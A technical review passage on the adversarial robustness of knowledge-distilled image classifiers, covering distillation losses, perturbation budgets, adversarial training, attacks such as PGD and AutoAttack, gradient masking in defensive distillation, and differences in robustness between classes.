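# Adversarial robustness of knowledge-distilled models and differences in robustness between classes

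## Distillation, adversarial examples and the usual test setup

Knowledge distillation trains a small neural network (the student) to reproduce the outputs of a larger network that has already been trained (the teacher). The aim is to get close to the teacher's accuracy with a network that fits on a phone or a camera. An attacker can make ordinary image classifiers, distilled or not, give a wrong answer almost every time by changing images so slightly that a person would hardly notice. Researchers can train networks to resist such attacks, but the training works best on large networks. Adversarial distillation is a family of methods that instead make a small student resistant by training it to imitate a large, resistant teacher.

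Researchers usually report a single figure, robust accuracy, which is the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly under an attack of a specified type and strength. This figure depends on the test setup, which usually consists of a loss function, an assumed attacker, a handful of network designs and four datasets of very small images.

### Soft labels and the distillation loss

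An image classifier ends in a layer that produces one score per class. These scores are the logits, and a function called softmax turns them into probabilities that add up to one. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, divided the logits z by a temperature τ before applying the softmax:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/\tau)}$$

At τ = 1 this is the ordinary softmax, and higher values flatten the result. Suppose a teacher with only three classes produces logits of 8, 4 and 0 for a picture of a cat:

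| | Cat | Dog | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| Probability at τ = 1 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0.0003 |
| Probability at τ = 4 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |

At temperature 1 the output hardly differs from the bare answer "cat". At temperature 4 almost a quarter of the probability is on dog, so the target also shows that this cat resembles a dog far more than a truck. The full distribution is called the soft label, and the bare answer, with all the probability on one class, is the hard label. Cho and Hariharan, in *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation* (2019), add a geometric interpretation: if several classes get high probability, the image may well lie close to the boundary between them, which a hard label can't convey.

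The student trains on a weighted sum of two terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}\big(y,\,p_S(x)\big) + \alpha\,\tau^2\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_T^{\tau}(x)\,\|\,p_S^{\tau}(x)\big)$$

Here p_S and p_T are the student's and the teacher's probabilities for image x, and the superscript τ marks the softened versions. CE is the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the student's probability for the correct class y. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between two distributions p and q, the sum over classes of p log(p/q), which is zero only when they are identical. The weight α lies between 0 and 1. The factor τ² compensates for the gradients of the soft term, which shrink roughly as 1/τ² when the temperature rises. Hinton and colleagues explain that without this factor, changing the temperature would also change the balance between the two terms.

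The temperature controls how heavily the loss penalises a student's errors among the wrong classes. For example, a student might give the same cat image logits of 8 for cat, 0 for dog and 4 for truck, swapping the teacher's values for dog and truck. Its cross-entropy against the hard label is 0.018, the same as the teacher's, so this term does not penalise the swap. The KL term is 0.07 at temperature 1 and about 2.5 at temperature 4, including the τ² factor.

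Hinton and colleagues tested distillation on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Their large network made 67 errors on the test set, and a smaller one trained without regularization made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the large network's soft labels at temperature 20, it made 74. They then removed every 3 from the student's training images. After they corrected a single bias term that was far too low, the student still recognized 98.6% of the 3s in the test set. A student therefore learns about a class partly from the teacher's outputs on images of other classes.

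Current work still starts from the two-term loss, and *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) states it in the same form. Adversarial distillation does not always keep the high temperatures, though. *AdvFunMatch* (2023), for example, fixes the temperature at 1.

### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, define an adversarial example as an input x′ that is imperceptibly similar to a labelled input x and yet makes the classifier output a different label. "Imperceptibly similar" is hard to turn into something a computer can check, so the field mostly substitutes a limit on size:

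$$\|x' - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

The left side is the largest change to any single value in the image, and ε is the perturbation budget. Nearly all the work on adversarial distillation uses ε = 8/255. A pixel's red, green and blue values are usually given on a scale of 0 to 255, so each can change by at most 8. A red value of 120, for example, can end up anywhere between 112 and 128. The attacker can change all 3,072 values of a 32×32 colour image at once, in whatever combination does the most harm.

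The budget has to be small because, as Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, an attacker who can move every value by more than half the range can turn any picture into a uniform gray, which defeats any classifier. They also regard this kind of limit as only one notion of similarity. A person would still call a picture the same after rotating it by a few degrees, but the rotation changes many pixels by far more than 8 steps. That puts it outside the budget, and the standard tests do not include it.

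In the usual threat model, the attacker also has full access to the network's parameters and gradients, which Lee and Chung (2025) call the white-box setting in *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation*. The attack succeeds if the network gives any wrong answer. An ordinary network has essentially no defence against such an attacker. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Collaboratively Guided Adversarial Robust Distillation with Teacher-Favorable Examples*, report that after ordinary training a ResNet-18, a common small network, correctly classified 95.28% of clean CIFAR-10 test images but only 0.01% under PGD-20, an attack that takes 20 small gradient steps within the budget.

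### Adversarial training and TRADES

The standard defence puts the attack inside the training loop. Mądry and colleagues write it as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

In the inner maximization, the attacker finds the permitted perturbation δ that maximizes the loss L for the current parameters θ. In the outer minimization, the trainer adjusts θ to reduce the loss on those perturbed images. In practice, each training step runs a short gradient attack on a batch of images (seven gradient steps in the CIFAR-10 experiments of Mądry and colleagues) and then updates the network on the perturbed images.

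A short gradient attack may not find the worst perturbation, because the inner problem has many local maxima. Mądry and colleagues therefore restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, which they took as evidence that other gradient-based attacks would do little better. This is good evidence about gradient methods, but it doesn't settle whether other kinds of search would do better. Their CIFAR-10 network reached 87.3% accuracy on clean images and 45.8% under a 20-step attack. According to Zhang and colleagues, adversarial training typically takes more than ten times as much computation as ordinary training.

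Gaining robustness also lowers clean accuracy, and Zhang and colleagues give a toy example in which this is unavoidable. Points are spaced evenly along a line, and the correct label flips every ε. A classifier that labels every clean point correctly has a decision boundary within ε of each point, so the attacker can push any point across. A classifier that gives the same answer everywhere is wrong half the time, but the attacker cannot make it any worse, so it is the better of the two under attack.

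From this they split the robust error into two parts. Natural error counts inputs that the classifier gets wrong even when clean. Boundary error counts inputs that it gets right but that lie within ε of the decision boundary. Their training method, TRADES, has one loss term for each:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\mathrm{CE}\big(y, f_\theta(x)\big) + \tfrac{1}{\lambda}\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x)\,\|\,f_\theta(x')\big)\Big]$$

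The KL term penalizes any difference between the network's output on the clean image and its output on the worst perturbed version, without using the label. This penalty pushes the decision boundary away from the data. TRADES adds a tiny amount of random noise to x before searching for x′, because the divergence and its gradient are both zero at x.

The weight 1/λ sets the exchange rate between the two errors. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, raising it from 0.1 to 5 lifted robust accuracy under a 20-step attack from 26.53% to 50.64% and lowered clean accuracy from 91.31% to 81.72%. (Some later papers, including that of Lee and Chung, write the same weight as λ instead of 1/λ, so "a larger λ" can mean opposite things in two papers on the same method.)

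The KL term has the same form as the soft part of the distillation loss, with the network as its own teacher. Replacing that teacher with a separate, more robust network gives a formula close to an adversarial distillation objective.

### Why small networks gain less

Mądry and colleagues offer a geometric reason why adversarial training favours large networks. A decision boundary that classifies clean images only has to pass between points, but a robust one has to pass between boxes that extend ε in every direction around each point, which can require a much more complicated boundary. They tested this on MNIST with networks of different sizes, the smallest with two filters in one convolutional layer and four in the next. Small networks trained against a strong attack gave the same answer for every image, although the same architectures could learn the task from clean images.

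The effect is milder at the sizes people actually use. Li, Liu and colleagues report results for three networks trained with the same adversarial method. Under AutoAttack, a fixed ensemble of four attacks, a large WideResNet-34-10 kept 54.33% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 kept 50.01% and the smaller MobileNet-V2 kept 47.12%. The two larger architectures barely differ in ordinary accuracy. Zhang and colleagues' WideResNet-34-10 reached 95.29% after ordinary training, against the 95.28% for ResNet-18 above. The training recipes differed, so the near-perfect match is partly luck. Still, a ResNet-18 seems to have enough capacity for clean CIFAR-10 but too little for CIFAR-10 under attack.

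That shortfall is why researchers distil robustness. Distillation alone is not a defence. Early results suggested that it weakened gradient-based attacks, but Carlini and Wagner then designed stronger attacks that defeated it. *Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation* (2026) recounts this history and summarises later work as showing that robustness comes from adversarial training and distillation transfers it efficiently, a summary most of the field would accept.

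Goldblum and colleagues measured how much robustness passes from teacher to student in *Adversarially Robust Distillation* (2019). Their teacher, an adversarially trained ResNet-18, had a robust accuracy of 44.46% under PGD-20. A MobileNet-V2 student trained to match the teacher on clean images alone had 38.21%. Their method, ARD, gives the student adversarial images and trains it to match the teacher's outputs on the clean originals. This raised the student's robust accuracy to 50.22%, above the teacher's.

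A student is normally less robust than a larger teacher. The best ResNet-18 and MobileNet-V2 students of Li, Liu and colleagues reach 52.46% and 50.86% accuracy under AutoAttack, while their WideResNet teacher reaches 54.33%. Distillation closes slightly more than half of the gap between the teacher and the same small networks trained without one. These figures are better read as a sign of the size of the benefit than as a final ranking, because Li, Liu and colleagues invented the winning method and reran all the competing methods themselves.

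### The usual networks and datasets

The same few network designs recur across papers. A WideResNet's name gives its depth and width, so a WideResNet-34-10 has 34 layers, each about ten times as wide as in the plain version. PreActResNets are residual networks that reorder the operations inside each block. The sizes below for the WideResNets and the 18-layer networks come from Lee and Chung, and the other two are the usual approximate sizes.

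| Network | Usual role | Parameters, in millions |
|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-34-10 | teacher on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | 46 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | teacher | 36 |
| WideResNet-70-16 | teacher | 267 |
| PreActResNet-34 | teacher on Tiny-ImageNet | about 21 |
| ResNet-18 | student | 11 |
| PreActResNet-18 | student on Tiny-ImageNet | 11 to 13 |
| MobileNet-V2 | student | 2 to 3 |

A ResNet-18 student has about a quarter of the parameters of the standard teacher, and a MobileNet-V2 student about a twentieth. Papers occasionally use other students. *ProARD* (2025), for instance, includes a ResNet-50 and a MobileNet-V3, with a WideResNet-34-10 as teacher. A bigger or more robust teacher does not always produce a better student. Lee and Chung's ResNet-18 students reached 41.08% robust accuracy when distilled from a WideResNet-28-10 with 63.38%, and 52.21% when distilled from a WideResNet-34-10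 with 56.94%.

The datasets are small in every sense:

| Dataset | Content | Image size | Classes | Test images per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | animals and vehicles | 32×32 | 10 | 1,000 |
| CIFAR-100 | animals, plants, objects, scenes | 32×32 | 100 | 100 |
| SVHN | digits from photographed house numbers | 32×32 | 10 | about 1,600 to 5,100 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | reduced ImageNet photographs | 64×64 | 200 | 50 |

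The last column matters when comparing classes, because accuracy measured on fewer images is noisier. If a class has a true robust accuracy of 20%, the standard error is about 1.3 percentage points on 1,000 test images, 4 points on 100 and nearly 6 on 50. With a hundred classes at that level of noise, some class will score well below its true accuracy by chance. This is one reason *FERD* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports the mean of the weakest tenth of classes on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet instead of the single weakest class.

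Training runs are typically long for such small images. Li, Liu and colleagues train for 300 epochs with a batch size of 128 and run ten attack steps on every image in each epoch. The setup has also changed little over the years. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) still uses CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, the 8/255 budget and WideResNet teachers of the sizes above. This makes results from different years easier to compare, though teachers and training recipes still differ. It also means that much of the field has tuned its methods on the same 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images.

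### The distance from deployed systems

It is mostly unknown how results on 32×32 images from ten classes carry over to large photographs, and real camera systems also photograph things outside any fixed set of ten classes. *How and When Adversarial Robustness Transfers in Knowledge Distillation?* (2021) tested distilled students on ImageNet, the standard collection of full-sized photographs, with a 40-step gradient attack and AutoAttack. It used 1,000 test images, or about one for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, which is enough to estimate a rough average but too few to tell a weak class from a strong one.

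There is even less evidence on newer architectures. Every network in the table above is convolutional, and findings about them may not hold for vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. *Proxy Robustness in Vision Language Models is Effortlessly Transferable* (2026) argues that conventional adversarial distillation does not suit vision-language models, which learn from images paired with text, because it always requires an adversarially trained teacher.

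The benchmark attacker is also stronger than most real attackers in one way and weaker in another. Few real attackers have access to the network's weights. When Li, Liu and colleagues crafted perturbations on a separate WideResNet and applied them to their ResNet-18 student, the student still classified 66.94% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 56.47% when the attacker could use the student's own gradients. But a real attacker has no reason to respect a limit of 8 steps per pixel value. Robust accuracy on these benchmarks is therefore useful for comparing training methods under fixed conditions, but it is a poor estimate of how often a deployed system would fail.

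Average robust accuracy also doesn't show how robustness differs between classes. In *Revisiting Adversarial Robustness Distillation from the Perspective of Robust Fairness*, Yue, Mou and colleagues (2023) trained a ResNet-18 student on CIFAR-10 with ARD and measured an average robust accuracy of 49.05% under AutoAttack, but only 16.90% in the student's weakest class. This raises the questions of how much of a teacher's robustness reaches each class and whether distillation leaves some classes with almost none.

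## How attacks measure robustness, from one step to an ensemble

Robust accuracy is the share of images on which an attack fails. An attack can fail either because no harmful perturbation exists within the budget or because the attack didn't find one that does. The measurement doesn't distinguish these cases, so it gives only an upper bound on the true robust accuracy. A weak attack gives a loose bound, and some training methods make a network look robust only because they disable the attack used in the test. The best-known example is defensive distillation, proposed in 2015.

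### One step: FGSM

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes the image once:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x, y)\big)$$

The attacker computes the gradient of the loss L with respect to the image, which gives the direction to move each pixel value to raise the loss. The sign function discards the gradient's size, so every value moves by the full budget unless its gradient is exactly zero. With a budget of 8/255, a red value of 120 becomes 128 or 112.

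FGSM needs only one gradient. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) notes that its inventors designed it to be fast rather than to find the best perturbation. It would find the worst perturbation in the budget if the loss were a linear function of the image. Real networks are not linear over that distance, so the gradient at the original image can be a poor guide to the loss elsewhere in the budget. In tests by Yue and colleagues on CIFAR-10, an ordinarily trained ResNet-18 kept 16.13% accuracy under FGSM but 0.00% under an attack with 20 smaller steps, so FGSM had missed perturbations that would have fooled the model on all of the remaining images.

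Carlini and Wagner also ran a harder test, in which the attack has to make the model predict a randomly chosen wrong class. Even with no limit on its step size, FGSM succeeded on only 51% of CIFAR-10 images, while a version that takes many small steps succeeded on all of them.

### Twenty steps: PGD-20

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the FGSM step with a smaller step size γ and recomputes the gradient each time:

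$$x^{(t+1)} = \Pi_\varepsilon\Big(x^{(t)} + \gamma\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x^{(t)}, y)\big)\Big)$$

The projection Π moves any value that has left the permitted range back to the nearest edge. With a step of 2 and a gradient that stays positive, the red value of 120 goes to 122, 124, 126 and 128. A fifth step would take it to 130, but the projection returns it to 128. If the gradient changes sign, the value moves back down, which can't happen in FGSM's single step. The attack starts from the original image or from a random point in the box around it. PGD-20 runs 20 such steps.

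*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) lists several weaknesses in how researchers use PGD. The step size is fixed, and the result depends heavily on it. The loss also tends to level off after a few iterations, so the number of steps is a poor measure of an attack's strength, and a run of 1,000 steps may be hardly stronger than a much shorter one.

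The choice of loss matters more than either of these. PGD normally maximizes the cross-entropy. Croce and Hein attacked 43 networks trained for robustness, and with cross-entropy the most successful fixed-step version left an average robust accuracy of 54.84%. An improved step-size rule lowered this to 54.00%. Keeping the fixed step but replacing cross-entropy with a loss proposed by Carlini and Wagner lowered it to 50.42%. Researchers first learned from defensive distillation that cross-entropy can fail badly as an attack objective.

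### Defensive distillation

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, proposed to use distillation for protection instead of compression. The procedure has four steps:

1. Train a network on hard labels with the softmax at a high temperature T.
2. Run this network over the training images and record its soft labels at temperature T.
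3. Train a second network of the same size on those soft labels, again at temperature T.
4. Set the temperature back to 1 and use the second network.

The procedure needs no adversarial images. To test it, Papernot and colleagues used an attack that picks a few pixel values and sets them to an extreme, with a limit of 112 changed values per image. They took 100 test images from each dataset and tried to turn each one into all nine wrong classes, which makes 900 attempts per network. The table shows how often the attack succeeded:

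| Training temperature | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 95.89% | 87.89% |
| 5 | 24.67% | 67% |
| 10 | 6.78% | 47.56% |
| 100 | 0.45% | 5.11% |

Clean accuracy changed by less than 1.4 points. Papernot and colleagues explained the result by smoothness. The gradient of the softmax output with respect to a pixel contains a factor of 1/T, so for fixed logits a higher temperature gives smaller gradients, and small changes to the image should then have little effect. This explanation seemed to fit their measurements, in which the average gradient at temperature 100 was below 10⁻⁴⁰ for 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 8 images without distillation. They expected the smoothness to remain in the weights after the temperature returned to 1, but said this needed further analysis.

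They also wrote that the defence would not start an arms race, since it was unclear how an attacker who knew about it could adapt. But they warned that other attacks, such as FGSM, might still work. Papernot and McDaniel (2016) then tested FGSM on MNIST in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*, and its success rate fell from 88.03% to less than 1.5% at temperature 100.

The weak point in the argument is the phrase "for fixed logits". Training does not keep the logits fixed. The first network has to fit hard labels after dividing its logits by T, so it learns logits about T times larger, and the second network copies them. Suppose that training at temperature 20 ends with the correct class 5 ahead of its only rival after the division. The raw gap is then 100, and at temperature 1 nothing divides it any more:

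| | Training, temperature 20 | Use, temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gap that enters the softmax | 5 | 100 |
| Probability of the rival | 0.0067 | 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| Probability p of the correct class | 0.9933 | 1 after rounding |
| Cross-entropy gradient for the correct logit, p − 1 | −0.0067 | 0 |

The gradient in the last row is with respect to the logit as it enters the softmax. The gradient for the rival's logit equals the rival's probability. At 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, it is far below 10⁻³⁸, roughly where 32-bit arithmetic begins to lose precision, so it usually becomes zero too. When both gradients are zero, the gradient for every pixel is zero, and FGSM and PGD return the image unchanged. Papernot and colleagues also computed in 32 bits, so most of their gradients below 10⁻⁴⁰ probably result from this rounding rather than from a smoother network.

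Dividing all the logits by 20 never changes which one is largest, so the same perturbed images fool the network at either temperature. The attacker has only lost the means of finding them, an effect researchers call gradient masking.

In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (July 2016) restored the missing division. They took the pixel-changing attack from the original tests, divided the logits by T before the softmax and made two smaller changes. At temperature 100, the success rate on MNIST rose from 0.45% to 96.4%, with about 36 changed pixels per image. The same modified attack succeeded on 86% of images against an undistilled network. They point out that the comparison isn't quite fair, because they had adjusted the attack to distilled networks, but it gives no sign that distillation helped.

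In their longer paper, which followed in August, Carlini and Wagner report that the absolute values of the logits added up to 5.8 on average in an ordinary network and to 482 in one distilled at temperature 100. Their new attacks found an adversarial example for every image they tried on the distilled networks. They also trained networks at temperatures from 1 to 100 and measured how far an image had to move before its class changed. The correlation between temperature and distance was −0.05, so raising the temperature did not make the network harder to fool, although it did make the older attacks fail more often.

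Adversarial examples made for one network often fool another, especially if the first network misclassifies them with high confidence. Carlini and Wagner used this to break defensive distillation without using the distilled network's gradients. They made examples on an undefended MNIST network, and at a high enough confidence setting nearly all of them also fooled the distilled one. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), FGSM examples made on an undistilled substitute network also fooled distilled targets, whatever the distillation temperature.

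Dividing the logits by T did not make FGSM work when the attack was applied directly to a distilled network, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why. *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn* (2019) reports that a simple targeted version of the gradient-sign attack gets past defensive distillation. The defence's inventors, Papernot and McDaniel, had already accepted in *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017) that attackers can evade it. They name gradient masking as a cause and propose a revised version.

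Fitting hard labels at a high temperature enlarges the logits in this way. Ordinary distillation at a high temperature does not, because its teacher has normally trained at temperature 1. The student matches that teacher's soft labels perfectly, at any temperature, when its logits equal the teacher's up to an additive constant. A modern student can still have misleading gradients for other reasons, so the choice of attack matters for it too.

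### The Carlini-Wagner margin loss

Carlini and Wagner's own attacks avoid the softmax altogether. They compare the logits directly, and for an attacker who accepts any wrong answer the loss is

$$\mathrm{CW}(x, y) = \max_{i \neq y} z_i - z_y$$

The margin loss is the highest wrong-class logit minus the correct-class logit. It is negative when the network is right and positive when it is wrong, and its gradient does not vanish when the logit gap is large. Carlini and Wagner compared seven possible objectives, each with three ways of keeping the pixel values valid. Cross-entropy, which earlier work had suggested most often, did worst, producing perturbations about three times as large as those from the best objective.

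The original C&W attack has no fixed perturbation budget. It searches for the smallest perturbation that makes the model predict a chosen target class, by minimizing the perturbation's size plus a constant c times the margin loss for that class. It repeats this for 20 values of c, with up to 10,000 gradient steps each. In papers on adversarial distillation, a column headed "C&W" usually refers to a version that needs much less computation. Yue and colleagues, for example, run it for 20 steps within 8/255, which in effect makes it PGD-20 with the margin loss in place of cross-entropy.

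This low-compute version has the same fixed step size as PGD, and it always pushes the input towards whichever wrong class currently scores highest, even if another would be easier to reach. The margin loss still depends on the scale of the logits, so an extreme enough rescaling could in principle mask its gradients too.

### AutoAttack and the DLR loss

Croce and Hein removed the dependence on scale with their difference of logits ratio, or DLR:

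$$\mathrm{DLR}(x, y) = \frac{\mathrm{CW}(x, y)}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

The numerator is the margin loss, and the denominator is the largest logit minus the third largest. Multiplying every logit by 100 multiplies the numerator and the denominator by 100, and the factor cancels. Adding a constant to every logit changes neither difference. The three-class picture of a cat from the first section, with logits of 8, 4 and 0, shows the effect:

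| Logits | Cross-entropy | Margin loss | DLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 4, 0 | 0.018 | −4 | −0.5 |
| 800, 400, 0 | 0 after rounding | −400 | −0.5 |

For a correctly classified image, the DLR loss lies between −1 and 0, reaching 0 when the highest score among the other classes equals the correct class's score. In Croce and Hein's comparison, robust accuracy on the same network was up to 21 points higher under the margin loss than under DLR, and never more than 5 points lower.

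AutoAttack combines this loss with three other ways of searching. An image counts as robust only if it survives all four attacks.

APGD-CE is PGD on the cross-entropy loss with a step size that it adjusts automatically. It starts with steps of 2ε, the full width of the permitted range, to explore widely at first. With the standard 100 iterations, it checks progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. If fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving, it halves the step size and continues from the best point found. A momentum term also carries over part of each previous move.

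Targeted APGD-DLR runs the same search with the DLR loss, once for each of the nine wrong classes with the highest logits on the clean image. The targeted loss replaces the strongest rival with the target class t:

$$\mathrm{DLR}_t(x, y) = \frac{z_t - z_y}{z_{(1)} - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(z_{(3)} + z_{(4)}\big)}$$

The denominator has to change because t may be the third-ranked class. In that case, the old denominator would make the loss −1 for every correctly classified image, so its gradient would be zero.

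Targeted FAB searches for the smallest perturbation that causes misclassification, rather than the highest loss inside the box. It treats the boundary between the correct class and a target class as locally flat, again for nine target classes. It uses the gradients of the logits, so it still works when the softmax saturates.

Square Attack uses no gradients, so masking them gives no protection against it. It makes random changes to the image, checks the resulting class scores and keeps the changes that bring the image closer to being misclassified, using up to 5,000 queries per image.

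Croce and Hein's results on CIFAR-10 show why it makes sense to combine four attacks. The table gives the accuracy of four networks under each attack, at budgets of 8/255 or very slightly less. Each row is named after the group whose defence Croce and Hein tested.

| Network | Clean | APGD-CE | APGD-DLR | FAB | Square | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 |
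| Atzmon and colleagues | 81.30 | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 | 40.22 |
| Xiao and colleagues | 79.28 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 |
| Chan and colleagues | 93.79 | 2.06 | 0.53 | 58.13 | 71.43 | 0.26 |

On the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues, the three gradient-based attacks agree to within half a percentage point. On the network of Atzmon and colleagues, the attack using cross-entropy finds almost no adversarial examples, although half of the correctly classified images are vulnerable. Croce and Hein found that nearly every entry of this network's gradients was zero, and that dividing the logits by a constant was enough to make plain PGD much more effective. The failure that defeated defensive distillation thus recurred in a 2019 model. FAB finds no adversarial examples on the network of Xiao and colleagues, and Square Attack misses most of the vulnerable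 images on that of Chan and colleagues.

Targeted APGD-DLR was the most dependable of the four attacks. It came within 12 points of the best attack on every deterministic network, while each of the others fell short by at least 59 points on at least one network. The full AutoAttack ensemble gave a lower robust accuracy than originally reported for 48 of 49 networks, by more than 10 points for 13 of them.

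### A distilled student that PGD overrates

The same problem can affect adversarial distillation. GAIRAT is a form of adversarial training that weights each training image by its difficulty, which it estimates from the number of PGD steps needed to change the network's answer. Yue and colleagues added this weighting to ARD, called the result GAIR-ARD and trained a ResNet-18 student on CIFAR-10 with each method:

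| | FGSM | PGD-20 | C&W | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARD, average | 58.77 | 51.65 | 51.25 | 49.05 |
| GAIR-ARD, average | 54.04 | 50.00 | 42.69 | 40.88 |
| ARD, weakest class | 28.10 | 21.60 | 19.70 | 16.90 |
| GAIR-ARD, weakest class | 34.60 | 32.60 | 20.70 | 18.90 |

GAIR-ARD's trade-off looks much worse under AutoAttack than under PGD-20. The drop in average robustness grows from less than 2 points to more than 8, and the gain in the weakest class shrinks from 11 points to 2.

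Most of the drop comes from changing the loss. PGD and C&W both use 20 steps and the same budget, but from PGD to C&W, GAIR-ARD's average falls by 7.3 points while ARD's falls by 0.4. This points to a problem with the cross-entropy gradients. Yue and colleagues observed that the weights of individual images differed by several orders of magnitude and suggest that this may cause subtle gradient masking. They did not test this directly, but the figures in the table fit their explanation.

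A weak attack can also hide how much robustness differs between classes, even in a student whose robustness is real. When the attack changes from FGSM to AutoAttack, plain ARD's average accuracy falls by about a sixth, while its accuracy on the weakest class falls by two fifths. Using a strong attack is therefore even more important for comparing classes than for measuring averages.

### Checking a table of results

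Accuracy should be highest on clean images, lower under FGSM, lower still under PGD-20 and lowest under AutoAttack. If accuracy is lower under PGD than under AutoAttack at the same budget, either the evaluation has an error or PGD used far more steps and restarts than usual. If FGSM lowers accuracy more than PGD does, the extra steps are weakening the attack, which suggests a bad step size or misleading gradients.

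The size of the gap between PGD-20 and AutoAttack is more informative than the order of the results, which is right even for GAIR-ARD. For the two adversarially trained and four conventionally distilled ResNet-18s that Yue and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10, the gap is between 2.6 and 4.7 points. For GAIR-ARD, it is 9.1 points. There is no agreed threshold, but a gap about twice as large as usual is a good reason to disregard the PGD figure. The same check is worth making for students distilled on synthetic images.

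Square Attack uses less information than a gradient-based attack, so it should do less damage to a sound network. The network of Xiao and colleagues fails this check, with 20.44% accuracy under Square Attack and 39.99% under APGD-CE. Carlini and Wagner also recommend making high-confidence adversarial examples on an undefended network and showing that they do not fool the defended one, but few results tables include this test.

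Readers cannot make most of these checks if a paper reports only FGSM and PGD-20. Its robust accuracies may still be roughly right, particularly for plain adversarial training, but a new weighting scheme or loss function needs a stronger test.

### What AutoAttack does not establish

Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack. AutoAttack failed to improve on the published figure in only one case, where it gave 52.84% and the original paper had reported 52.81%. The original paper used PGD with 200 iterations and 180 restarts, which requires far more computation.

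The targeted attacks are also limited to nine target classes, which cover every wrong class on CIFAR-10 but only 9 of 99 on CIFAR-100 and 9 of 199 on Tiny-ImageNet. Square Attack and APGD-CE can still lead to any wrong class, so the gap in coverage is probably small, but the bound may be somewhat looser on those two datasets.

An AutoAttack score also applies only to one kind of perturbation at one budget. A student with 50% robust accuracy at 8/255 may do much worse at 12/255, and the test does not cover rotations.

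A fixed set of attacks also can't replace an adaptive attack, one designed for a particular defence. Carlini and Wagner broke defensive distillation with an adaptive attack, by working out why the existing attack failed and changing that part. Croce and Hein likewise had to alter AutoAttack for networks that make random choices when they classify an image, by averaging 20 gradients at every step and leaving out FAB. The altered version reduced one such network's robust accuracy from the published 52.8% to 26.3%.

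AutoAttack also does not guarantee that the images that survive it are robust. A guarantee requires a proof that no perturbation within the budget changes the model's answer, and such proofs give a lower bound on robust accuracy. For one MNIST network, trained to make these proofs possible, the proven bound was 93.32% and AutoAttack gave 93.96%, so the true value lies between the two. The usual CIFAR-10 students at 8/255 have no such proofs. In 2020, methods with proofs were still well behind adversarial training at budgets of that size. Some later work reports certified scores for individual classes, which are a different kind of measurement from accuracy under attack.

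## What the student is trained to match

Methods for distilling robustness differ in the target the student is trained to match and in the images used for training. The method that needs the least compute trains the student on clean images only, using a robust teacher's soft labels. *Adversarially Robust Distillation* reports that distilling a MobileNet-V2 this way took about 5 hours on one graphics card, compared with 41 hours when every training step included an attack. If clean images transferred enough robustness, one robust teacher could be used to train many small robust networks, each with roughly the compute of ordinary training.

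### Clean images only

Goldblum and colleagues trained their students on the soft part of the distillation loss alone, which means α = 1 in the formula of the first section. The students saw flipped and cropped training images but no adversarial ones. With an ordinarily trained ResNet-18 as teacher, the students had 0.0% accuracy under PGD-20. Robust teachers gave very uneven results. The table shows clean accuracy and accuracy under PGD-20, with a MobileNet-V2 as the student in every case:

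| Teacher | Dataset | Teacher, clean / PGD-20 | Student, clean / PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 76.54 / 44.46 | 76.86 / 38.21 |
| WideResNet-34-10, adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 84.41 / 45.75 | 92.49 / 5.46 |
| WideResNet-34-10, TRADES | CIFAR-10 | 84.92 / 56.61 | 85.60 / 21.69 |
| WideResNet-34-10, adversarial training | CIFAR-100 | 59.90 / 28.36 | 25.54 / 1.30 |

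The ResNet-18 teacher passed on most of its robustness to the student. The WideResNet teachers were more robust but passed on much less, and almost none on CIFAR-100.

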